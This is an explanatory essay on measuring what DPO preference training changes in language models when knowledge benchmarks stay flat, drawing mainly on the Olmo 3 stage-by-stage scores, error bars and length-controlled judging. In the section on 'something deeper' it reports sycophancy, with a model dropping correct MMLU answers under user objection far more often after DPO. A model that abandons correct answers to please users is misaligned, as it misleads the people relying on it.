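# Inferring what preference training changed when capability benchmarks stay flat

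## What preference training does and what has to be explained

Preference training is a late stage in turning a language model into an assistant. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark one in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected, and adjust the model so that answers like the chosen ones become more probable relative to answers like the rejected ones. Human or machine judges often rate the model's answers much higher afterwards, while its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning barely change.

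*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores after each stage of training for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model in Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open family of language models. Between the checkpoint (saved copy) just before preference training and the one just after, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 67.1 to 69.1. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares its answers with those of a fixed rival, rose from 21.8% to 43.3% after correction for answer length. Some other scores, especially in mathematics, changed much more than MMLU, but the two-point gain on MMLU does not obviously explain why the judge favoured the model about twice as often.

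### From base model to assistant

A base model learns only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The developers of Olmo 3 trained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. They trained the 7B model on 50 billion more to extend the length of text it can handle. The second phase included some instructions and written-out reasoning, so even this base model was trained on text that looks like an assistant's.

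In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developers gather prompts with example answers and train the model to make those answers more probable, token by token. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained on about 2.15 million prompts at this stage. It started from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think, not from the base model. Olmo 3 Think is a sister model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

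The next stage is preference training, which for Olmo means direct preference optimization (DPO) on about 260,000 pairs of answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that no judge compared the answers in 125,000 of these pairs. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen answer, a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer, and the developers assumed the large model's answer was better. GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000 pairs, and the remaining 10,000 are conversations of several turns. The final stage is reinforcement learning, in which programs check the model's answers to mathematics, code and formatting tasks and a model judge scores its chat.

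*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar sequence, used to make InstructGPT from GPT-3. Contractors wrote example answers for SFT and then ranked the model's outputs. A separate reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning tuned the language model to score well on it. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but it makes the same underlying assumptions.

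### The objective

Start with how judges choose. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that the better-scoring answer wins more often the larger the gap:

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \frac{e^{r^*_1}}{e^{r^*_1}+e^{r^*_2}} = \sigma\big(r^*_1-r^*_2\big)$$

Here $r^*_1$ and $r^*_2$ are the hidden rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a gap of 1 gives 73%.

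Training should raise the reward without letting the model wander off, so the objective subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\, y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and the reward $r$ is an estimate of the hidden $r^*$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's own answers and equals zero when the two models agree. $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the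 reference model. A small $\beta$ can raise the win rate but lower test scores. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), DPO with $\beta$ at 0.01 reached the highest win rate of any setting, yet scored 1.5% lower on average on standard benchmarks than the paper's own method.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known exact solution to this objective:

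$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The formula multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. In theory, then, preference training reweights answers that the SFT model could already have given. That makes a flat knowledge score less surprising, and it fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that ability comes from pretraining and later training mainly selects a format and style. It does not prove that claim, because real training only approximates the formula, and an update made for one prompt changes weights that the model also uses for every other prompt.

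Solving the same equation for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Put that into Bradley-Terry and $Z(x)$ cancels, because both answers share a prompt. What remains is a loss that needs only the two models and the labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\, s(y_w) - \beta\, s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

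Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $s(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The average is now over the labelled pairs.

In a hypothetical example, the prompt is "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?", the rejected answer is "100 °C.", and the chosen answer is "Water boils at 100 °C (212 °F) at sea level." The reference model gives the short answer a probability of 0.10 and the long one 0.02, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, the trained model is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. After some updates, the trained model gives the long answer a probability of 0.04 and the short one 0.05. The logarithms are now +0.693 and −0.693, the bracket comes to 0.139, and the loss is 0.626. The pair's weight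 in the next update has also dropped from 0.5 to 0.465, because the model's preference between the two answers has moved slightly toward the label.

The short answer is still more likely than the long one, because the loss measures only change relative to the reference. The loss can improve even if both answers become less likely. If the long answer's probability fell to 0.01 and the short answer's to 0.025, the loss would be 0.659, still lower than at the start.

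The Olmo developers use a variant that divides each logarithm by the number of tokens in its answer, and they set $\beta$ to 5. If the long answer has ten tokens and the short one has five, the first set of changes gives a bracket of 1.04 and a loss of 0.303.

The judge may have preferred the long answer because it gave the Fahrenheit figure, or just because it used full sentences. The loss does not depend on the reason. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) writes the reward as a sum of separate scores, one for each property of an answer that is associated with winning. It shows that training then pushes the model towards all of these properties together, including those that only coincide with the label. Writing the reward as this sum requires the properties to be statistically independent, which length and thoroughness are not. Even without that assumption,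 one label per pair does not identify which difference between the answers led to it.

### What the two scores record

A capability benchmark has an answer key. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the paper that introduced MMLU, describes multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with at least 100 test questions in each. In the Olmo 3 version, the model may reason in writing first, but a script then extracts its final choice, and only that choice is graded. If the boiling-point question were on the test, both answers above would get the same mark.

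A judged comparison has no answer key. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer 805 instructions. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, reads each pair of answers and outputs the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The length-controlled version fits a regression to the judgments and uses it to estimate the win rate with the difference in length set to zero. The judge may well catch a factual error, but no rule fixes how it weighs correctness against tone, layout and completeness.

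Preference ratings and capability benchmarks also cover different tasks. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort the requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% of them, classification 3.5%, and question answering from a supplied text 2.6%. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, fell during the same training.

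A win rate measures how often one answer beats another, but it is a poor measure of the margin. A small advantage that appears in every answer, such as a clearer opening sentence, can reverse the result in a large share of close comparisons. If we assume each model has a single fixed reward, we can use the Bradley-Terry model to convert the two Olmo win rates into reward differences. The deficit against the baseline then shrinks from 1.28 to 0.27, a gain of about one unit, which means the later checkpoint should beat the earlier one about 73% of the time. This conversion is rough, since rewards vary by prompt and judges are not always consistent, but it suggests the size of the effect to explain.

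### Three candidate explanations

*Style* is whatever a rewrite could remove without changing the content. An evaluator can strip the headings, warm opening and bullet points from the answers a model gives after preference training, keep every claim, and judge the answers again. The part of the gain that disappears was style. Rewriting is imprecise, since the rewriting model also makes unintended changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), a method for finding out what reward models respond to, deals with this by rewriting twice, once to change the attribute and once to change it back. It then compares the two rewrites, so that both contain the rewriter's unintended changes.

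*Helpfulness* is content that serves the asker better, and it must be demonstrated by task results, such as code passing its tests or a reader filling in a form correctly. A judge's preference is not enough, because that is what is being investigated. The Fahrenheit figure is content, and it is useful to an American cook. Some cases are awkward to classify because the layout itself helps, as when numbered steps keep a reader from skipping one. The numbering is style by these definitions, because a rewrite could remove it, but a task test would show that it has practical value.

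*Something deeper* covers changes that neither of these tests would reveal. One kind is a change in disposition, a tendency that holds when the prompts and the format change. Blank and colleagues measured one that MMLU scores would not show. They took 1,000 MMLU questions that all their models answered correctly and had a simulated user object to each answer, in eleven different wordings. The Olmo 3 7B model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. Because the test includes only questions the models answered correctly, lost knowledge does not explain the increase. Another kind is internal. Training may alter how the model represents something such as truth, or it may leave the representation alone and alter the readout, the step from what the model represents to what it outputs. The third kind is a change in an ability that the benchmarks did not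 cover.

The three can occur together, and probably do. A single training pair can reward a tidier layout, a useful extra fact and a habit of going along with the user. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of the gain each explains. Even if style explains a large share, the model's disposition may also have changed in a way that barely affects the win rate.

### Which checkpoints to compare

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant combines the effects of SFT and preference training, so a change made by SFT can be mistaken for an effect of preference training. Often this is the only comparison available. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that most releases, including Llama 3, come without intermediate checkpoints. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on contested topics throughout training. In one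 run, SFT raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with most of the increase in the first tenth of the stage. Preference training on standard data usually changed stances little after SFT.

Sometimes the error is the opposite one. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tests whether advice sets aside the asker's goal. On one of its measures, the OLMo-2 7B model did so in 52.3% of cases both as a base model and after SFT, and in 13.8% after DPO. How much each stage contributes can also depend on model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* measured how much each stage narrows the range of story continuations that are plausible under the model. SFT cut that range by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% in the 7B OLMo-2, compared with 14.9% and 25.6% in the 13B model.

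Averages that compare only the base model with the final model can hide even more. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on multiple-choice exams of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after post-training, and concludes that capability did not substantially change. But the score on a chemistry olympiad exam rose by 11.6 points, while the SAT math score fell by 5.2. Without scores from between the stages of post-training, outside readers can't tell which stage caused which change.

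The effect of preference training is therefore best measured by comparing the checkpoints just before and just after it, on the same prompts and with the same settings. For Olmo 3 Instruct, that means comparing SFT with DPO and leaving out the final model, which has also been through reinforcement learning. Adding a third model, the SFT checkpoint given more SFT on the chosen answers alone, helps separate the effect of the contrast within preference pairs from that of exposure to good answers. Ettinger and colleagues tried this on a development version of Olmo 3 Think and found that the contrast mattered. The extra SFT lowered the model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same chosen answers, paired with worse ones, raised it to 72.9.

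Even a clean before-and-after comparison measures the effect of training from only one starting checkpoint. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made eleven SFT checkpoints of one Llama model, with survey answers ranging from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, and gave each the same further training. DPO on evenly balanced data left each checkpoint close to where it began, whereas a second round of SFT on balanced data moved them all to the middle. Checkpoint selection may also account for some of the difference between the two released Olmo checkpoints, because the developers tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO and chose which checkpoint to release based on benchmark scores, answer length and hands-on trials.

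## Check whether the capability benchmarks really stayed flat

A flat benchmark score may mean that the model's ability did not change, or that the test was too small to detect the change. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs to know how much a score can move by chance.

### The error in a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. Another draw would have produced a slightly different score. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

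$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of correct answers and $n$ is the number of questions. MMLU has 14,042 test questions. At a score of 67%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.67 \times 0.33 / 14{,}042} = 0.004$, or 0.4 points.

Olmo 3 Instruct 7B's MMLU score rose from 67.1 to 69.1. Both scores have sampling error, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.56 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives a range of roughly 0.9 to 3.1 points. This range excludes zero, so the gain is small but not noise. On a test of 200 questions, the same two scores would give an interval from about −7 to +11, which is too wide to show whether the model had improved.

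This calculation overstates the uncertainty because both checkpoints answer the same questions. If a draw happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question and then computes the standard error of those differences. The difference is zero on questions that both models get right or both get wrong. If $p_d$ is the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right, the standard error is approximately $\sqrt{p_d/n}$.

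Suppose preference training corrected the model's answer on 8% of MMLU questions and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 6%. The net gain is two points, $p_d$ is 14%, and the standard error falls from 0.56 to 0.32 points on the same questions. This calculation requires the results for each question, but the Olmo 3 tables give only averages, so an outside evaluator would have to rerun both released checkpoints.

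The same checkpoint can also score differently between runs, because the evaluation samples the model's answers at random. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated 14 models three times each to measure this variation. The standard deviation between runs averaged 0.22 points on MMLU and 0.25 on MATH, but 1.24 on AlpacaEval and 1.48 on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Their published 7B scores are averages of three runs.

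More runs do not make up for a shortage of questions. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems. The Olmo developers average 32 attempts at each, which gives a precise score for those problems but leaves considerable doubt about how the model would do on 30 others. In one of Miller's worked examples, a test has 198 questions and each model answers each question once. The comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, that threshold drops to 7.5 points.

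Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### Showing that nothing changed

If a test detects no difference, that alone does not show that two models are equally good. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, makes this point about models that developers have compressed to save memory, and the statistics carry over directly. The evaluator first declares a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The two models count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies inside that margin. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests. The number of questions it needs is

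$$n = \left(\frac{2.49\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

where $m$ is the margin. The constant allows a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence and an 80% chance of declaring it when the true difference is zero. In Singh's data, a compressed model and its original typically disagree in correctness on 14% of MMLU questions. Showing that they are within two points of each other then takes 2,164 questions, and showing that they are within one point takes 8,656. Preference training may well change more answers than compression does, and that would push both numbers up.

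Olmo 3 Think 7B's MMLU score went from 74.9 before preference training to 74.8 after it. Even without pairing, the 90% interval for the change runs from about −0.95 to +0.75 points. This is good evidence that the score stayed flat, since the interval is well within a two-point margin and just within a one-point margin.

A difference can also be real and still fall inside the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, set a margin of 10 points between the two languages. Paired tests detected a difference for four models, but no difference exceeded 4.8 points, so all four models counted as performing equivalently in both languages. Ten points would be a generous margin for claiming that preference training left ability unchanged. The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the scores, because it is easy to find one afterwards that makes any result look flat.

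### The Olmo 3 scores by stage

Ettinger and colleagues report the following scores for the two 7B models, before and after preference training. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. BigBenchHard has 23 reasoning tasks, ZebraLogic has logic puzzles, and PopQA has short factual questions.

| Test | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO | Think, SFT | Think, DPO |
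|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 67.1 | 69.1 | 74.9 | 74.8 |
| PopQA | 16.5 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 24.7 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 | 48.6 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 77.9 | 75.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 67.8 | 75.1 |
| BigBenchHard | 51.0 | 69.3 | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| ZebraLogic | 18.0 | 28.4 | 57.9 | 60.6 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 94.4 | 92.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 57.6 | 62.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.8 | 43.3 | 43.9 | 50.6 |

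Whether capability stayed flat depends on which benchmarks you look at. For the Instruct model, MMLU, IFEval and LiveCodeBench rose by an average of 0.4 points, while MATH, BigBenchHard and AIME 2025 rose by an average of 15.3. Reporting either group alone would not be dishonest, and a short paper could easily include only one.

In the Think model the pattern is nearly the reverse. BigBenchHard hardly changed and MATH fell by two points, but LiveCodeBench rose by 7.3. The changes also differ by model size. LiveCodeBench fell by 1.2 points in the 7B Instruct model but rose by 14.2 in the 32B one. We therefore can't reliably assume that tests that looked flat for one model will be flat for another.

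PopQA scores probably reflect both factual knowledge and how willing a model is to offer a name when it is unsure. The score rose by about four points in both 7B models, but the Instruct model's score then dropped from 20.7 to 14.1 during reinforcement learning. It seems unlikely that the model gained and lost so many facts in two short stages of training.

Some of the Instruct model's large gains may be the recovery of an ability that SFT had made harder to use. Its SFT stage began with the Think SFT checkpoint, which scores 94.4 on MATH and 84.1 on BigBenchHard when it writes out its reasoning first. The Instruct SFT data had no such reasoning, and after training on it the model scored 65.1 and 51.0. Preference training raised the scores to 79.6 and 69.3, still well below those of the Think SFT checkpoint. Recovery does not explain the Think model's gains on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

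### How worse answers can teach

People long saw preference training as a way to make models more agreeable to users, and it's not obvious why it should improve math. The Olmo developers expected it to because they built their data around delta learning, which pairs a strong model's answers with a much weaker model's. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the difference between chosen and rejected answers can improve a model even when the chosen answers are no better than what the model already writes. The first test used something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote 5.9 headings on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs with three headings in the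 chosen answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Pairs with equal numbers of headings left the average almost unchanged, at 6.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference, toward more headings, and went far beyond the number in either answer.

The same thing happened when the paired answers differed in general quality. Geng and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, another open model from the Allen Institute, to prefer answers from a 3B Llama model to answers from a 1B one. Tülu's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 76.0 to 81.5. This result is the most convincing because the 3B Llama scored only 75.7. Tülu's MATH score also rose, from 31.2 to 40.9, but the 3B Llama was already better than Tülu at MATH, so imitation could have contributed.

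The paper also proves a version of the result for a simple linear classifier. Each classifier is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and the vector of a perfect classifier, $\theta^*$. Let $u_c$ and $u_r$ be the vectors of the better and worse teachers, scaled to length one, and let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of their angles with $\theta^*$. Training a student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, in the direction $u_c - u_r$. The part of that movement that points towards the perfect classifier is

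$$(u_c - u_r)\cdot\theta^* = \alpha_c - \alpha_r$$

This is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are bad. A student with a cosine of 0.8 can learn from teachers at 0.5 and 0.2, even though copying the better teacher would make it worse. The movement also includes the teachers' mistakes, but with many dimensions these are almost unrelated to the student's own, so they do little damage if training stops early enough. A language model is not a linear classifier, but the Olmo developers also found that more data eventually hurt some scores. ZebraLogic and AlpacaEval peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME 2024 was still improving.

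The quality gap between paired answers has to be large enough for training to improve benchmark scores. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models of different sizes and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Benchmark gains grew with the average difference in rating up to about 0.55, then levelled off. Pairing answers from a 72B model with answers from a 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse, perhaps because training lowered the probability of answers that were better than its own.

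Olmo 3 is an imperfect test of learning from weak answers because Qwen3-32B, which wrote its chosen answers, scores 71.0 on AIME 2025, well above the 58.8 of the development version of Olmo 3 Think before preference training. Olmo's AIME score still followed the same pattern as the average over ten benchmarks. Further SFT on Qwen's answers lowered it to 52.8, while DPO raised it to 66.3. The contrast between chosen and rejected answers may also have taught the model other things. Blank and colleagues connect the same kind of pairs with Olmo's growing tendency to give up correct answers.

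### Did the model solve problems it could not solve before?

A higher score can mean that the model solves new problems, or that it solves the same problems more reliably. Evaluators try to distinguish these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts has a pass@16 of 81%. If preference training only makes the model give its better answers more often, pass@1 should rise a lot, and pass@k for large $k$ should rise little or fall, because the answers become less varied.

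Results on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, fit the reliability account. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) evaluated 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints on it, including the base model. With 16 attempts per problem, every checkpoint solved between 94% and 97% of the problems. With a single attempt, the base model solved 56% and the finished Think model solved 93%.

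Ettinger and colleagues, however, compared pass@k for Olmo 3 Think 7B before and after preference training on harder problems, from AIME 2024 and 2025. The preference-trained checkpoint was ahead even at 32 attempts, the most they plotted. They conclude that preference training expanded what the model can solve.

The result is evidence against the idea that training only reshuffled answers the SFT model already gave fairly often. But 32 attempts can easily miss problems that the SFT model solves only rarely. If it solves a problem once in 200 attempts, its pass@32 is only 15%. If training raises that rate to one in 20, pass@32 rises to 81%, and the problem looks newly solvable even though the SFT model could already solve it. With 30 problems in each exam, a handful of such cases would be enough to separate the curves.

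### Longer working and tidier answers

Part of the gain in mathematics may come from longer responses. Ettinger and colleagues report that MATH and AIME scores rise with response length. They also found that preference pairs tend to favor longer answers. In a fifth of their unfiltered delta-learning pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. Limiting this difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data lowered MATH and AIME scores, though testers preferred the shorter answers. The limit did not apply to the mathematics prompts, so the pairs there could still favor longer solutions.

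An experiment by Karouzos and colleagues gives some idea of how much written reasoning improves accuracy. When they suppressed it in the Olmo 3 Think checkpoints, leaving the weights unchanged, accuracy fell by 28% on the algebra part of MATH and by 32% on the geometry part. These drops are at least as large as the whole gain from preference training in the Instruct model, but they probably exaggerate the effect, since nobody had trained the Think model to answer without reasoning.

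Longer working probably contributes to the accuracy gap, but these results don't show how much. An evaluator could find out by giving both checkpoints the same token limit and comparing their accuracy at several limits. If the gap closes when the answers are equally long, preference training mainly taught the model to keep working rather than improving its mathematical skill, though that would still be useful to someone who wants the right answer.

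How the script extracts the final answer from a model's output can matter just as much. Singh changed only the extraction rule on GSM8K, and one fixed model's measured accuracy went from 23.2% to 56.6%. If preference training teaches a model to finish with a clearly stated answer, its score can rise even if its reasoning doesn't improve. An answer format that the script can't read could also hide a real gain. The easiest safeguard is to read a sample of the answers that the script marked wrong.

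Overlap between training and test data is another concern. By Karouzos and colleagues' measure, several tests, including IFEval and parts of MATH, share 7% to 30% of their text with Olmo's post-training data. Most of the tests they checked share 2% or less.

### Data chosen by a judge

Delta learning is a fairly recent way to build preference data. The more common method uses a strong model to score several answers, then pairs a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one. Ettinger and colleagues compared the two methods on a development version of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, starting from the same SFT checkpoint.

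| Preference data | MMLU | BigBenchHard | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 67.6 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 23.8 |
| Judged by GPT | 67.6 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 47.5 |
| Judged by GPT, with deliberately weak rejected answers | 68.5 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| Delta learning | 68.7 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 46.1 |
| Delta learning and GPT-judged pairs together | 69.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 49.8 |

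With ordinary GPT-judged data, the AlpacaEval win rate doubled and the MMLU score did not change. An evaluator who saw only those two results might conclude that capabilities had stayed flat, and would miss a gain of nearly seven points on MATH. Training on each of the four datasets brought the win rate to between 46% and 50%, but the BigBenchHard scores differ by as much as 17 points, so an evaluator can infer very little from the win rate about which abilities changed.

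On BigBenchHard, neither kind of data alone raised the score by more than six points, but the two together raised it by 19. The developers take this as a sign that the model learns complementary things from the two sources. Another possible explanation is that the model learned from the combined data to give its answers in a form the scoring script accepts, and the averages can't rule that out.

Older models from 2024 show a similar mixture, with knowledge scores staying nearly flat while mathematics scores rose. *Tülu 3* (2024) describes an open training recipe in which GPT-4o judged the preference data. In Geng and colleagues' scores for the 8B model, preference training raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 12.2% to 32.8%. BigBenchHard stayed at 69.2 and PopQA went from 29.6 to 30.3, but MATH rose from 31.2 to 42.6. For the 7B version of OLMo 2, trained on similar data, MMLU went from 61.4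 to 61.9 and PopQA from 23.6 to 23.5, while GSM8K rose from 73.5 to 83.1.

The training method also affects the result. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that uses a separate reward model, on the same preference data. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher in reasoning and 2.9 higher in coding, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. On data from StackExchange, a question-and-answer website, only PPO improved on the SFT model. A flat score after DPO therefore doesn't prove that the same data couldn't improve the model with another method.

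### Other ways to miss a change

Some benchmarks stay flat because the model's score was already near the maximum. Olmo 3 Think 7B scored 94.4 on MATH before preference training, so even a large improvement could have added only a few points. Some of the remaining errors may also come from faulty questions that no model can get right. A harder test of the same skill can show improvement that MATH can't, and the same model scored 5.1 points higher on AIME 2025 after preference training.

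Multiple-choice tests leave out most of what an assistant does, so they can miss large differences between models. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which asks for written analysis of language and literature, reports that human graders gave two base models 2.5% and 2.7% of the available marks, far below the post-trained versions of the same models. The base models answered every question but rarely gave the analysis it asked for. Some of the gap comes from differences in prompts and output limits, and the comparison covers all of post-training, not just preference training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* compared its base and post-trained models only on multiple-choice questions, because the base model's weaker grasp of instructions would have made a comparison of written answers unfair. Its flat average therefore doesn't show whether written answers changed.

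The individual exams in that comparison are also too short to support strong conclusions. The chemistry olympiad exam has 60 questions, so its 11.6-point rise amounts to seven more correct answers. The standard error of the difference, without pairing, is about nine points.

Finally, a benchmark score can stay flat because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, and the share of questions on which correctness changed was typically about five times the net change in score. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Harmon (2025) separately counts the questions a model newly gets right and newly gets wrong after post-training, in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. Harmon found that SFT or reinforcement learning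 on base models brought moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic, along with low to moderate forgetting.

Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that guesses will change its answer from one run to the next. The evaluator can measure how many by running the SFT checkpoint twice and counting the questions whose results change. If 5% change between those runs and 14% change between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, preference training altered which questions the model gets right, even if the average scores are the same.

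## Separate length and formatting from the judged gain

Olmo 3 Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval doubled during preference training even after correction for answer length, so length, as that correction measures it, doesn't explain the whole gain. But the correction doesn't adjust for headings, bold text, lists or tone. An evaluator can estimate how much of a judged gain comes from presentation by statistically analyzing existing judgments, or by rewriting the answers and collecting new judgments.

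### The regression behind length control

The logistic regression that Dubois and colleagues fit to the judge's preferences has terms for the model, the length of its answer and the instruction:

$$P(\text{tested model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\Big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. $\Delta L$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $\phi$ is the weight of the length term. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and $\psi$ is the weight of that difficulty for the tested model. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero removes the length term, and the average of the resulting probabilities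 is the length-controlled win rate.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before length control and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The correction also lowered the scores of several open models trained on preferences, which tended to write long answers. One model trained with DPO fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while an older GPT-4 model with much shorter answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

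Length-controlled win rates can still depend somewhat on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the answer length requested. This may be leftover length bias, or the model may write better answers at some lengths.

The correction can also be badly wrong when it predicts results for lengths the model rarely produces. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to length and raised it to 25.9%. The published version penalizes large values of $\phi$, which reduced this to 12.2%.

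### From win rates to a share of the gain

In an invented example, a judge compares a model's answers from before and after preference training, and the later checkpoint wins 65% of the time, so its log-odds of winning are $\ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62$. Its answers are typically one standard deviation longer, and the fitted $\phi$ is 0.55, so length contributes $0.55 \times \tanh(1) = 0.42$. Subtracting this leaves 0.20, which corresponds to a win rate of 55%. About a third of the gain remains ($0.20/0.62 = 0.32$), and the regression attributes the rest to length.

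Log-odds are the natural unit because the terms of the regression add up on that scale. A rise from 50% to 55% increases the log-odds by 0.20, while a rise from 90% to 95% increases them by 0.75, even though both are five percentage points.

The share is much less certain than the win rates. With 805 win-or-lose comparisons, a 95% interval around the adjusted 55% runs from about 51.6% to 58.4%. Even treating the raw 65% as exact, the share of the gain that remains after adjustment could be anywhere from 10% to 55%. It would be reasonable to report that presentation probably accounts for a good part of this gain, but not that it accounts for 68% of it.

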